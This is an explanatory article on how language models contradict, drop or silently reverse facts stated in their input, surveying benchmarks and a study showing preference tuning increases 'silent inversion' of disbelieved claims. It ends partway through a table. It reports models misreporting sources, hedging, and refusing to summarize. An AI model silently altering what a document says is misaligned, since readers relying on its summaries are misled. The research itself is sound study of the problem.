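# How language models contradict or ignore facts stated in their input

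## Faithfulness to the input and truth about the world

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, with each piece continuing all the text before it. People often give these models text to work from, such as a contract to summarize, a medical record to search, or a question with conditions attached. They expect the answer to be based on that text, and it usually is. But sometimes the answer contradicts something the text plainly states or omits something important, and the reader can't detect the error from the answer alone.

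In an invented example, a doctor asks a model for a one-line summary of this clinical note: "Woman, 34, three days of cough. No fever. No history of diabetes. Takes metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome." The model answers, "34-year-old diabetic woman on metformin with a three-day cough." The summary has the right age, cough and drug, but it contradicts the note by calling the woman diabetic. The error is understandable because most people who take metformin take it for type 2 diabetes, but the note includes both an explicit denial of diabetes and another reason for the drug.

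Researchers have no settled name for this failure. They use terms such as context faithfulness, intrinsic hallucination, context-memory conflict and instruction overriding, which overlap but don't mean the same thing. The *input* is everything the model receives for a task, including instructions, documents, records and the question. Many researchers call it the context. A *stated fact* is a claim that appears explicitly in the input, including a denial such as "no fever". *Stored knowledge*, also called parametric knowledge, is what the model learned in training and holds in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An *override* is an output that replaces, reverses or drops a stated fact or condition. A *context-memory conflict* occurs when the input contradicts the model's stored knowledge. The diabetes summary is an override but not a clear context-memory conflict, because no model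 has stored facts about this woman, only, at most, a general link between a drug and a disease.

### One summary, two verdicts

*Faithfulness* means that the output agrees with the input, whether or not the input is true. *Factuality* means that the output agrees with the world, whether or not the input contains the claim. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how hallucination tests differ, distinguishes the two by the evidence used to check a claim, which can support the claim, contradict it or leave it undetermined. The evidence for faithfulness is the source that the user provided or the documents that a system retrieved, while the evidence for factuality is knowledge of the world as of some date. The date matters because a sentence about who holds an office can become false without any change in whether it agrees with a given document.

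Since the evidence differs, so can the verdicts. The clinical note yields all four combinations.

| | True of the patient | False of the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the note | She has no diabetes. The summary repeats "no history of diabetes". | She does have diabetes, and the note is wrong. The summary repeats "no history of diabetes". |
| Unfaithful to the note | She does have diabetes, and the note is wrong. The summary reads "diabetic". | She has no diabetes. The summary reads "diabetic". |

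A true but unfaithful summary matches the patient, but a doctor who relies on it will believe that the note records diabetes and will never learn that the note needs correcting. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student's essay that describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A model summarizes the essay as if the student had described him correctly, so a teacher who graded from the summary would miss the mistake. A faithful but false summary passes on the errors in the record. A checker will miss the first problem by comparing the summary only with the patient, and the second by comparing it only with the note.

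### Where the terms come from

Research on automatic summarization gave the distinction its current form. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) collected one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles from four neural systems, along with the sentence the BBC journalist had written for each article. Three annotators marked every part of each summary that the article did not support and classified it as an intrinsic or extrinsic hallucination. An *intrinsic hallucination* misrepresents material from the document. For example, one system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" from an article that mentions Khan only as a likely candidate. An *extrinsic hallucination* adds information that a reader could not infer from the document. For example, a fifth system, which the team left out of the human assessment, correctly dated the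 same election to 2016, although the article never gives the year.

Between 17 and 20 percent of each system's summaries contained an intrinsic hallucination, and between 63 and 72 percent contained an extrinsic one. Those systems are long obsolete. The journalists added something to the article in 73 percent of their sentences, about as often as the systems did, but misrepresented it in only 7 percent. Human writers routinely add background and seldom distort the source, which is a good reason to count the two errors separately. Maynez and colleagues even defended additions that were true and improved the summary, but over 90 percent of the extrinsic hallucinations in their data were false.

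Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) later adopted slightly different definitions in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is a claim that the source can neither support nor contradict. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. The phrase about Khan arguably moves from intrinsic to extrinsic under these definitions, because the article does not deny that Khan once held the office. Ji and colleagues also distinguished factuality from faithfulness, but noted that some authors made them the same thing by treating the source itself as the "fact".

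The scheme was hard to apply to chatbots, because a user who asks only a question supplies no document for the answer to contradict. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides hallucinations into *factuality hallucination* and *faithfulness hallucination*, then divides the second into three types. Instruction inconsistency is a departure from what the user asked for, as when the model answers the question "What is the capital of France?" after being told to translate it into Spanish. Context inconsistency is a departure from the supplied text, as when a passage places the Nile's source in the Great Lakes region of central Africa and the summary places it in the mountains. Logical inconsistency is a contradiction within the answer, such as a worked equation in which 8 divided by 2 comes to 3. This last type is an odd fit for the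 faithfulness category, since an answer can contradict itself on a point the input doesn't mention.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) still uses this division, treating instruction inconsistency and context inconsistency as separate things to detect. But its context category includes both claims that conflict with the supplied text and claims that the text merely fails to support, so a score on that category cannot show how often a model contradicted a stated fact. Papers also use the same terms differently. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) uses "context-conflicting" for self-contradictions and "input-conflicting" for departures from the source. Labels often differ in meaning between benchmarks, and Belikova and Rykov warn that scores from different benchmarks are directly comparable only when, among other things, their labels mean sufficiently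 similar things.

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has the most useful current list for overrides. It distinguishes eleven types of hallucination, with separate categories for contradictions, additions and omissions. "Contradiction with input content" is output incompatible with the supplied text, as in the example of the diabetic woman. "Baseless information" is unsupported material in a task that demands strict adherence to the text, such as a family history of heart disease, had the summary included one. "Information omission" is the loss of details in a task that calls for a complete and accurate account. The definitions specify the kind of task because in some tasks, such as writing a story, the writer is supposed to add things. The categories can also be difficult to apply. The detector that Xu and colleagues trained on them tended to confuse contradictions of the input with contradictions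 inside the output.

### The forms an override takes

The most direct form of contradiction reverses a statement's *polarity*, which is whether it affirms or denies something, as the diabetes summary does. A real case appears in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), in which emergency physicians compared summaries by GPT-4, a 2023 model, with the original notes. One summary gave the result of a HINTS exam (a bedside check of eye movements in dizzy patients) as positive when the note recorded it as negative. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) treats negation errors in clinical notes as a separate category. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *silent inversion* for output that reports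 the opposite of the source with no sign that anything has changed.

An override can also substitute one entity for another, as with the source of the Nile. Substitution and reversal often occur together. Ji and colleagues give the example of a Chinese sentence meaning "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday", which is translated into English as "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore". The translation changes the name, negates the verb and omits the day. One of the GPT-4 summaries described a patient as a former smoker. According to the reviewer, the patient was a former drinker and had never smoked, so substituting one substance for the other also reversed the patient's smoking history.

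Omitted facts are harder to judge, because a summary has to leave most things out. Williams and colleagues counted an omission only when the reviewing physician thought the missing item was relevant. A missing denial, such as "no history of diabetes", is especially easy to overlook, and without it the reader cannot tell whether the patient denied having diabetes or nobody asked.

A model can repeat every name and number in a claim and still change how certain the claim sounds. Zahraei and colleagues describe outputs in which "confirmed" becomes "claims" or "alleges", so the reader mistakes a finding for a rumour. Models can also make a claim sound more certain. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten types of error in summaries of financial texts. Along with negation flips and entity swaps, the list includes lost qualifiers, which make a tentative statement definite.

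The last form is the broken constraint. A *constraint* is a condition stated in the input that the answer must meet, such as "do not use the word Paris". If a model given that constraint is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris", the answer is true and contradicts no document, but it is still an override. Xu and colleagues therefore separate missed requirements of format, length, subject or tone from contradictions of content.

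A model can also express doubt about its source without overriding it. Zahraei and colleagues accept an output that reports the source's claim intact and adds a separate, explicit disclaimer. For example, "No history of diabetes recorded; patient takes metformin, please confirm the indication" would be a cautious and faithful summary of the note.

### The other faithfulness

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Many papers study whether those steps show how the model really reached its answer, and they also call this "faithfulness". *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) defines it as whether the stated reasoning reflects the model's actual computational process. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which a misleading hint in the input changes the answer but the written reasoning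 never reveals the hint's influence. This is almost the reverse of an override, because something in the input had too much effect. Even qualified terms can have more than one meaning. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), "contextual faithfulness" refers to tests that alter the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes as expected, not to agreement between an answer and a source document.

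A model can explain accurately how it reached an output that is unfaithful to the input, or give an inaccurate explanation for a faithful one. For example, a model might write "metformin usually means diabetes, so the patient is diabetic", and that inference might be exactly how "diabetic" got into the summary. The explanation is then accurate, but the model has overridden the denial of diabetes stated in the input. Another model might copy the denial correctly and add a justification that played no part in the result.

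### From input to output

Models handle text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. To choose the next token, the model computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the logits to probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Only the differences between logits matter, because the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits. Suppose the summary has reached "34-year-old" and the candidates are "woman" and "diabetic". If the logit for "diabetic" is higher by 1, "diabetic" is about 2.7 times as likely as "woman", and if it is higher by 3, about 20 times as likely. *Decoding* is the procedure that picks a token from these probabilities, for instance by always taking the most likely one. The chosen token becomes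 part of the text that the model continues, so one bad choice can determine the rest of the sentence.

A language model turns tokens into logits through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. Each token has a list of numbers, which every layer revises. Components called *attention heads* carry information from one token's position to another's. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism as each token weighting and aggregating information from other tokens in the sequence. In the clinical note, "No" can change what "diabetes" contributes to the summary only if attention heads carry information from "No" to other positions. The note affects only the numbers passing through the layers. Stored knowledge is in the weights, which stay fixed and transform those numbers, so the note and the stored knowledge both affect the same logits.

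Huang and colleagues describe how training sets a model's weights. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text and acquires most of its stored knowledge. *Supervised fine-tuning* continues the training on pairs of instructions and good responses, so that the model follows requests instead of merely extending them. *Preference tuning* uses pairs of better and worse answers. In one version, developers train a separate model to predict which answer people prefer and then adjust the language model to score well with it. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the separate model and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. None of these stages necessarily rewards agreement with the input. Maynez and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that training a summarizer to reproduce reference summaries word by word does not necessarily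 reward faithfulness.

*Retrieval-augmented generation* changes a model's input without changing its weights. A system searches a collection for relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question, usually because the model's stored knowledge is out of date or not detailed enough. The search doesn't help if the model then disregards the documents in its answer.

The model may have called the woman diabetic for several reasons. Its learned association between metformin and diabetes may have raised the score of "diabetic" more than the denial lowered it. The "No" may have had little effect on how the model's layers processed "diabetes", so the model responded as if the word had appeared alone. Preference tuning may have favoured a certain kind of answer over an exact one. Or the model may have followed a common pattern in one-line summaries, which often open with a chronic illness.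 All of these produce the same wrong word, so rereading the summary can't distinguish them. A *paired test*, which runs the same item twice with one thing changed, can help. If "diabetic" disappears when the metformin is removed, the mention of the drug probably contributed to the error. If the summary is the same with or without the "No", the denial had no visible effect.

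## Stored knowledge that replaces what the text says

Researchers test whether stored knowledge overrides the input by altering a text on a well-documented subject. They replace an entity, such as a person, place or date, with a false one of the same type, then ask the model to summarize the altered text or answer a question about it. If the text now has Isaac Newton where the original had Albert Einstein, but the summary has Einstein, the model has overridden the text. Einstein's name was no longer in the input, so the model must have supplied it from stored knowledge, perhaps helped by clues in the surrounding sentences.

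The standard version of this test comes from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021). The team picked questions whose answer was a named entity and replaced every mention of that answer in the accompanying passage with another entity of the same type. They then measured the *memorization ratio*, which is the number of original answers the model gave divided by the number of original and substitute answers combined. The ratio was higher for dates and numbers than for names, and higher for questions whose answers had appeared in the model's training. When the team instead replaced a number with a word in questions whose answers had appeared in training, the model gave the original answer at least 83 percent of the time. A substitute that doesn't fit is easy to reject, so the result depends partly on how natural the substitute looks.

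*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) extended the test to many passages at once. Memorization of between 2 and 15 percent remained even after the researchers altered every passage. Both papers studied models built only to answer questions, not today's chat models.

### True names restored in summaries

Li and colleagues ran the test on chat models and called output *harmful factuality* if it replaced an error in the source with the true fact. They took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and falsified them in two ways. For a soft swap, they used BERT, an older language model, to represent an entity as a list of numbers. They then added random noise to the numbers and took the word in BERT's vocabulary closest to the result, so "Einstein" might become "Bohr". For a hard swap, they asked GPT-4o for a false replacement of the same type and similar length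 that was not a synonym. Eight models from OpenAI and Meta then summarized the altered texts, rephrased them and answered questions about them.

A program checked which names appeared in each output and sorted every swapped entity into one of four outcomes. These are the percentages for summaries by two of the models:

| Entity in the summary | GPT-4o, soft swap | GPT-4o, hard swap | GPT-4o-mini, soft swap | GPT-4o-mini, hard swap |
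|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the false one (faithful) | 10.66 | 18.71 | 11.42 | 17.06 |
| Only the true one (harmful factuality) | 5.35 | 2.11 | 2.81 | 1.51 |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Neither | 83.34 | 78.32 | 85.25 | 80.77 |

After soft swaps, GPT-4o restored the true entity in just over 5 percent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so about half as often. The rates are low mainly because summaries are short and leave most entities out. Of the entities GPT-4o mentioned in any form, it gave only the true one about a third of the time after soft swaps and about a tenth after hard swaps. The soft method replaces even a long name with a single word, so some substitutes may have looked like mistakes an editor would fix. Adding more noise made little difference. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 5.88 to 6.25 percent, which could be chance.

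When both names appear in the output, the model may be correcting the text openly. In an example from Li and colleagues, a text describes Kilimanjaro as the highest mountain in the world, and a model writes that Everest, not Kilimanjaro, is the highest. The output still misreports the text, but a reader can at least see the disagreement.

When summarising, GPT-4o restored entities more often if they appeared early in the text. After soft swaps, it restored 11.81 percent of entities from the first quarter of a text, 2.35 percent from the middle half and 0.97 percent from the last quarter. Much of that difference arises because summaries favour the opening of an article. Of the entities that GPT-4o mentioned at all, it restored about 41 percent from the first quarter and 21 percent from the last, which is about a twofold difference. Rephrasing keeps more of the text, and its rates were much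 closer together, at 18.0, 16.6 and 13.7 percent.

How central an entity was to the text mattered more. To identify the central entities, the team had a model summarize each original text and collected the names it included. GPT-4o restored 20.5 percent of these names after soft swaps and 7 percent after hard ones. The facts most likely to appear in a summary are therefore also the ones a model is most likely to change.

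Larger models restored more, with the rate for Meta's Llama models rising from 1.88 percent at 1 billion parameters (weights) to 4.78 percent at 8 billion. Li and colleagues reason that a model with more stored knowledge can draw on more of it to make corrections. In their summary results, the highest rate of all eight models belonged to o4-mini, a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Its rate was 7.65 percent after soft swaps and 3.54 percent after hard ones. These figures don't support their suggestion that reasoning models resist the error better.

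The models departed from the text much more often when the true answer was one of the options. After hard swaps, GPT-4o chose the text's false entity over the true one only 67 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 83 percent for the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

Adding a short instruction to "only use the context and knowledge in the given text", and not the model's own knowledge, cut the rate of harmful factuality in summaries roughly in half for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The original prompt was only a request to summarize the text, with no guidance on handling errors.

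### Questions about a false passage

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of about 4,900 questions in three tasks. Each task includes an instruction to answer using only the information provided. In the first, a language model has removed the evidence for the answer from a passage, so the right response is "unknown". In the second, two passages support different answers, so the right response is "conflict". The third, the counterfactual task, uses about 1,000 multiple-choice questions from school science. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a passage of several paragraphs supporting a factually wrong option, which the benchmark counts as the right response.

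Ming and colleagues tested 18 models available by September 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score on the first task, about 62 percent, while Microsoft's Phi-3-medium scored 7 percent. On the second task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both exceeded 93 percent. The benchmark's best-known result comes from the third task, where GPT-4o answered 96.3 percent of the science questions correctly with no passage. When given a false passage, it chose the answer supported by that passage only 47.5 percent of the time. People scored 95 percent on a sample. Only this task sets a passage directly against stored knowledge. A model that answers an unanswerable question may be using stored knowledge, but it may also be guessing from what is left of the passage.

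Larger models often did worse on the counterfactual task. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) lists scores of 68.5 percent for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 55.2 percent with 70 billion, and 75.7 percent for Phi-3 mini and 60.8 percent for Phi-3 medium. But Cohere's Command R+ beat the smaller Command R, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 73.9 percent, was far ahead of GPT-4o. On the unanswerable questions, the larger Llama 3.1 beat the smaller one by about 10 points.

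Some of the claims planted in the counterfactual passages are also absurd, because Ming and colleagues picked the wrong options at random. One question asks why a tree branch floats on water, and the passage describes wood as magnetic, which is counted as the right answer. A reader could accept that wood is magnetic and still doubt that this explains floating. By a stricter check, only 68.9 percent of the passages clearly contained the answer they were meant to support, but the drop in accuracy remained when the team counted only those.

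Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five newer models on a small sample of these FaithEval questions: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They started with 25 questions and kept only those that every model reliably answered correctly without a passage. They also used false passages about general facts, psychology, economics and health. The models followed the false passage most of the time on every set except FaithEval. However, the prompt didn't tell the models to rely on the passage, so a model that stuck to textbook physics was arguably answering the question as asked.

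Luo and colleagues suggest that FaithEval's claims are easy to resist because they are plainly false. Their second experiment, which put false documents into realistic writing tasks, supports this. As the documents became more plausible, the share of responses that flagged a conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter. A benchmark of absurd claims will therefore show more overrides than a user would see with ordinary errors, such as a wrong date in a report.

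### A much smaller effect in sentences written from data

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, expected models to handle false data less faithfully than true data but found hardly any difference. Their inputs were sets of one to nine *triples* (short records of a subject, a relation and an object) about local Czech and Slovak topics. They made false versions by swapping in real entities of the same type, and fictional versions by swapping in invented ones. Nine open-weight models turned each set into a sentence or two in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers, producing over 100,000 outputs.

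A *model judge*, a language model that scores another model's output, rated each output for faithfulness from 1 to 5. With Kimi K3 as the judge, outputs for matched inputs averaged 4.49 when the input was true, 4.46 when it was fictional and 4.44 when it was false. Before rounding, the difference between true and false inputs was 0.049. Each wrong entity lowers the score by one point under the scoring rules, so one extra wrong entity in every 20 outputs would be enough to produce the whole difference.

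Some of the errors were clear cases of stored knowledge overriding the input. When the input gave a false date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl had not yet been born. Its instructions were to use only the triples and to preserve every date exactly.

The penalty may have been small because the models hadn't stored the facts. A model with no stored date for a battle can't replace a false date in the text with the correct one. Kochelka and colleagues deliberately chose obscure local subjects, because models may have been trained on the data in established benchmarks. The best model sorted the inputs into true, false and fictional with 54 percent accuracy, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The team also grouped the outputs by how each model had labeled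 the input. The two largest models averaged 4.94 on inputs they labeled true and 4.92 on those they labeled false, and the medium-sized models did slightly better on inputs they labeled false. These results weaken the explanation but don't rule it out, because a model can label a date false without having stored the correct one.

### What a weaker judge would have found

The team had tuned the scoring prompt with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, but switched to a better judge after anonymous reviewers urged it to. On the same outputs, DeepSeek's scores gave a penalty for false inputs of 0.177, three to four times as large as the better judge's. With DeepSeek alone, the team would have reported a clear context-memory conflict.

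The researchers chose between the judges, DeepSeek and Kimi, by scoring outputs themselves and comparing the results. DeepSeek came within one point of the human score on 81 percent of the 540 outputs used for tuning. On 108 outputs held back from tuning, it matched the human score exactly only 48 percent of the time, against 71 percent for Kimi. The judges also differed in how often they reported unsupported information. In the two largest models' outputs, DeepSeek reported it in 3.2 percent of cases where the model had considered the input true and 10.7 percent where it had considered the input false, while Kimi reported it in 0.6 and 0.7 percent.

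Even Kimi favored outputs for true inputs. It scored them 0.35 points higher than the human annotators did, but scored outputs for false inputs only 0.16 points higher. This difference of 0.19 is nearly four times the remaining penalty that Kimi was supposed to measure, so that penalty could come from the judge and not from the models. The difference can't be subtracted from the penalty, though, because the annotated sample deliberately included many difficult outputs.

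Earlier studies that relied on a model judge may have overstated the effect in the same way, unless they compared the judge with people on true and false inputs separately. A judge can agree with people on average and still grade one kind of input more harshly. The criticism doesn't apply directly to the scores for Li and colleagues' summaries or to FaithEval's counterfactual scores, which come from matching names and answers. But matching can detect only that a name appears, not what the sentence claims about it.

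### What makes an override more likely

A model is more likely to keep a well-known fact than an obscure one, and some models are more likely to keep an answer they gave before reading the text that contradicts it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films and books, each asked after one false sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer between 97 and 99 percent of the time. When the models answered first and then saw the false sentence, Gemini's rate hardly changed, but Claude and GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer about 85 percent of the time. Their rate was about 71 percent for the third of subjects with the most Wikipedia page views and about 95 percent for the third with the fewest.

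Without any document, the five models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, so many of the cases counted in those high rates did not involve a model abandoning a correct answer it had learned.

Changing the instruction had the largest effect of anything Jeripity Venkata tested. All five models followed the false sentence essentially every time when told to use only the document. When told instead to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed it in 6 to 12 percent of cases, Llama 4 Maverick in 51 percent and DeepSeek V3 in 71 percent.

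An extra instruction helped in Li and colleagues' study but not in Kochelka and colleagues', possibly because the original prompts differed. Li's prompt simply asked for a summary. Kochelka's already had strict rules against adding or changing anything, and another paragraph telling the models to treat even implausible triples as authoritative worsened the average score by only 0.012. But an instruction is not always enough, since GPT-4o had one in FaithEval and still followed the false passage less than half the time. FaithEval used older models, its passages contradicted basic science instead of film credits, and it listed the true answer among the options. Any of these could explain the difference.

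The results on model size also conflict. Larger models restored more true names in Li and colleagues' summaries and often did worse on FaithEval's false science. In Kochelka and colleagues' test, larger models were more faithful overall, and false inputs lowered their scores by about 0.02 points, compared with about 0.07 for the smallest. However, Li and colleagues checked only whether a true name came back, while Kochelka and colleagues' score covers every kind of error. Small models made many errors unrelated to stored knowledge, such as failing to write in Upper Sorbian at all. Larger models have stored more facts that can override a text, but they also make fewer of these other errors.

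## How training makes models alter claims they disbelieve

The false facts in the previous section were mostly harmless, such as wrong names, dates and film credits. Documents can also contain claims that developers train models not to spread, such as dangerous medical advice or ethnic stereotypes. Summarizing such a document means reporting claims that the model's training discourages it from repeating. Zahraei and colleagues measured how often models report these claims as written and how that rate changes across training stages.

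### Document pairs that differ in one claim

The FaithConflict dataset contains 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template, about 264 words on average, which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The *confirming* document contains a claim the researchers expected models to agree with, and the *opposing* document contains one they expected models to reject. In one pair, the confirming document concludes that infants should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden infant death, and the opposing document concludes that they should sleep on their stomachs.

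The dataset has three groups of pairs. The safety group has 386 pairs, 104 on false health and science claims and 282 on prejudice against social groups. The capability group has 248 pairs on mathematics and plain facts, such as whether the Sun orbits the Earth. The subjective group has 306 pairs on political, moral and open scientific questions. It serves as a control because the researchers expected models to hold no firm belief about these questions.

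The surrounding text is the same within a pair, but the claims can differ in more than their truth. One confirming claim is "Race does not determine behavior, intelligence, or character", and its opposing claim is "Black people are harder to work with". A model could reject the second because it is demeaning, regardless of whether it is false. The researchers also decided which claims models would reject without first testing each model's knowledge, a step that Luo and colleagues took. Such a test would have helped with claims about the multiverse, though it hardly matters for a claim that the Earth is flat.

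The team tested 22 *checkpoints* (saved versions of a model) from eight model families. Nineteen were open-weight checkpoints with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the other three were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The main prompt asked only for a one-sentence summary. The team chose summarization because a summary's sole purpose is to report what the source says.

### Eight ways to handle a claim

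A model judge classified each summary as showing one of eight behaviors. The invented examples below all summarize a document in which a study confirms that the Sun orbits the Earth.

| Behavior | Example |
|---|---|
| Faithful report | "A large study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth." |
| Transparent disclaimer | "A large study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. [Note: this contradicts established astronomy.]" |
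| Hedging | "A large study claims that the Sun orbits the Earth." |
| Editorial labeling | "A large study falsely concluded that the Sun orbits the Earth." |
| Appended correction | "A large study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. However, the Earth orbits the Sun." |
| Interpretive reframing | "This text is a parody of a research report about the Sun." |
| Refusal | "I can't summarize this document." |
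| Silent inversion | "A large study confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun." |

Faithful reports and transparent disclaimers count as faithful, and the other six behaviors count as failures. A transparent disclaimer differs only slightly from an appended correction, which counts as a failure, since both report the claim and then dispute it. The distinction affects the results for Claude Sonnet, which appended corrections to 23.4 percent of the opposing documents on mathematics and facts.

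The main measure is the *FaithGap*:

FaithGap = faithful rate on confirming documents − faithful rate on opposing documents

Claude Sonnet faithfully summarized 99.0 percent of the confirming documents and 66.7 percent of the opposing ones, so its FaithGap is 32.3 percentage points. Subtracting the two rates removes failures unrelated to the claim, so a model that summarizes everything badly will have two low rates and a small gap.

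To check the judge, five people labeled 100 outputs as faithful or unfaithful, and their majority verdict matched the judge's every time. The true rate of disagreement is therefore probably below about 3 percent. That is far too low to produce a gap of 30 points, but not much below the smallest gaps. All 100 outputs came from one model, and the judge may be less reliable on another model's writing.

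### Gaps in every model

When asked only for a summary, all 22 checkpoints had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 points. They summarized at least 94.5 percent of the confirming documents faithfully, so they could do the task. The average gap was 30.7 points in the safety group, 16.8 in the capability group and −0.4 in the subjective group.

The smallest gap belongs to a version of Tulu-3 8B fine-tuned without safety data. For 835 of the 940 pairs, its two summaries were either both faithful or both unfaithful. In 70 pairs only the summary of the confirming document was faithful, and in 35 only the summary of the opposing document was. *McNemar's test*, which is designed for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 835 pairs and asks whether a split of 70 to 35 could be luck. If the claim made no difference, each of the 105 remaining pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and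 the expected split would be 52.5 to 52.5. The test statistic is

(|70 − 35| − 1)² / (70 + 35) = 34² / 105 ≈ 11.0

where the 1 is a standard correction for using whole counts. Chance alone would produce a value this large about 9 times in 10,000.

Zahraei and colleagues ran 44 of these tests, which makes it more likely that at least one looks significant by chance. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0011, and the p-value for the smallest gap (0.0009) is still below that. But the test also assumes that the pairs are independent, and some of them apply the same negative framing to different social groups, so the evidence for this gap is somewhat weaker than its p-value indicates. This doesn't cast doubt on the larger gaps, such as Claude Sonnet's split of 311 to 7.

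The test also doesn't measure how big or serious an effect is. The difference of 35 pairs is only 3.7 percent of 940 (the published figure of 3.8 comes from subtracting rounded rates), but most of it consists of silent inversions, which rose from 0.5 percent of summaries for confirming documents to 3.7 percent for opposing ones. Hedging stayed at around 5 percent for both.

### Model size and training stage

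Larger models usually had larger gaps. Meta's Llama 3.1 had a gap of 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion, and Aya Expanse had a gap of 14.3 points with 8 billion and 21.1 with 32 billion. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that better models are less faithful, but DeepSeek-V3, one of the three they class as frontier models, had a gap of 15.8 points, well below that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

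Size also mattered less than training. The developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 released checkpoints from successive training stages, so the team could measure the gap after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can verify.

| Model | FaithGap after supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
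| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

DPO at least doubled the gap in three of the four models and almost exactly doubled it in the fourth. The larger Tulu-3 had a slightly smaller gap than the 8-billion-parameter version before DPO and a larger one afterwards. The final round of training changed little.

In the safety group, Tulu-3 70B's faithful rate on opposing documents fell from 90.9 percent before DPO to 36.3 percent after it, while silent inversions rose from 6.2 to 46.9 percent. DPO made failures seven times as common without much changing their mix. Silent inversions made up about 68 percent of failures before DPO and 74 percent after. Zahraei and colleagues describe the change as a shift from visible hedging to invisible reversal, but hedging also rose, from 2.3 to 4.9 percent of all summaries.

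A separate analysis followed preferences through training without generating new text at each stage. For each document, the team sampled 128 summaries from the final OLMo-3 7B and labeled them as faithful or unfaithful. They then had the earlier checkpoints score the same summaries:

score = [log P(summary given the document) − log P(summary alone)] / length of the summary

The score measures how much the document raises the probability of the summary, per token. The team counted how often a faithful summary outscored an unfaithful one for the same document, so a rate of 0.5 would mean no preference. The rate stayed above 0.5 at every stage, so the model still tended to score faithful summaries higher even after DPO. In the safety group, the rate dropped sharply at DPO and recovered only partly, and the final model ended below the model that had only been pre-trained. In the other two groups,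 the rate ended higher than it started.

### Why preference tuning might cause this

Zahraei and colleagues propose that the pairs of answers used in DPO teach the model to treat repeating a false claim as a much more serious error than misreporting a document. If the people or models choosing between answers want harmless ones, they will reject a faithful summary of a harmful claim and prefer one that softens or corrects the claim.

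To test this, the team used the Tulu-3 project's *reward model*, which predicts the answers people prefer. They used fixed templates to write one faithful and one unfaithful response to each document, then scored both with the reward model. The faithful response scored higher in 97.4 percent of subjective pairs, 78.6 percent of safety pairs, half of health misinformation pairs, and only 23.1 percent of pairs involving plain factual errors.

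This is indirect evidence, because DPO doesn't use a reward model. The result also depended on how the team made the responses. When they compared real model outputs instead of templates, the reward model showed no significant preference either way on safety topics. The researchers suggest that it scored the real corrections higher because they were well written.

In the best test of the safety explanation, the team trained two copies of the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B with the Tulu-3 recipe, one on all the data and one without examples in which the assistant refused, warned or otherwise showed caution. Another language model identified those examples. The team then repeated some of the remaining examples so that both copies were trained on the same amount of data.

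| FaithGap | Full data | Safety data removed |
|---|---|---|
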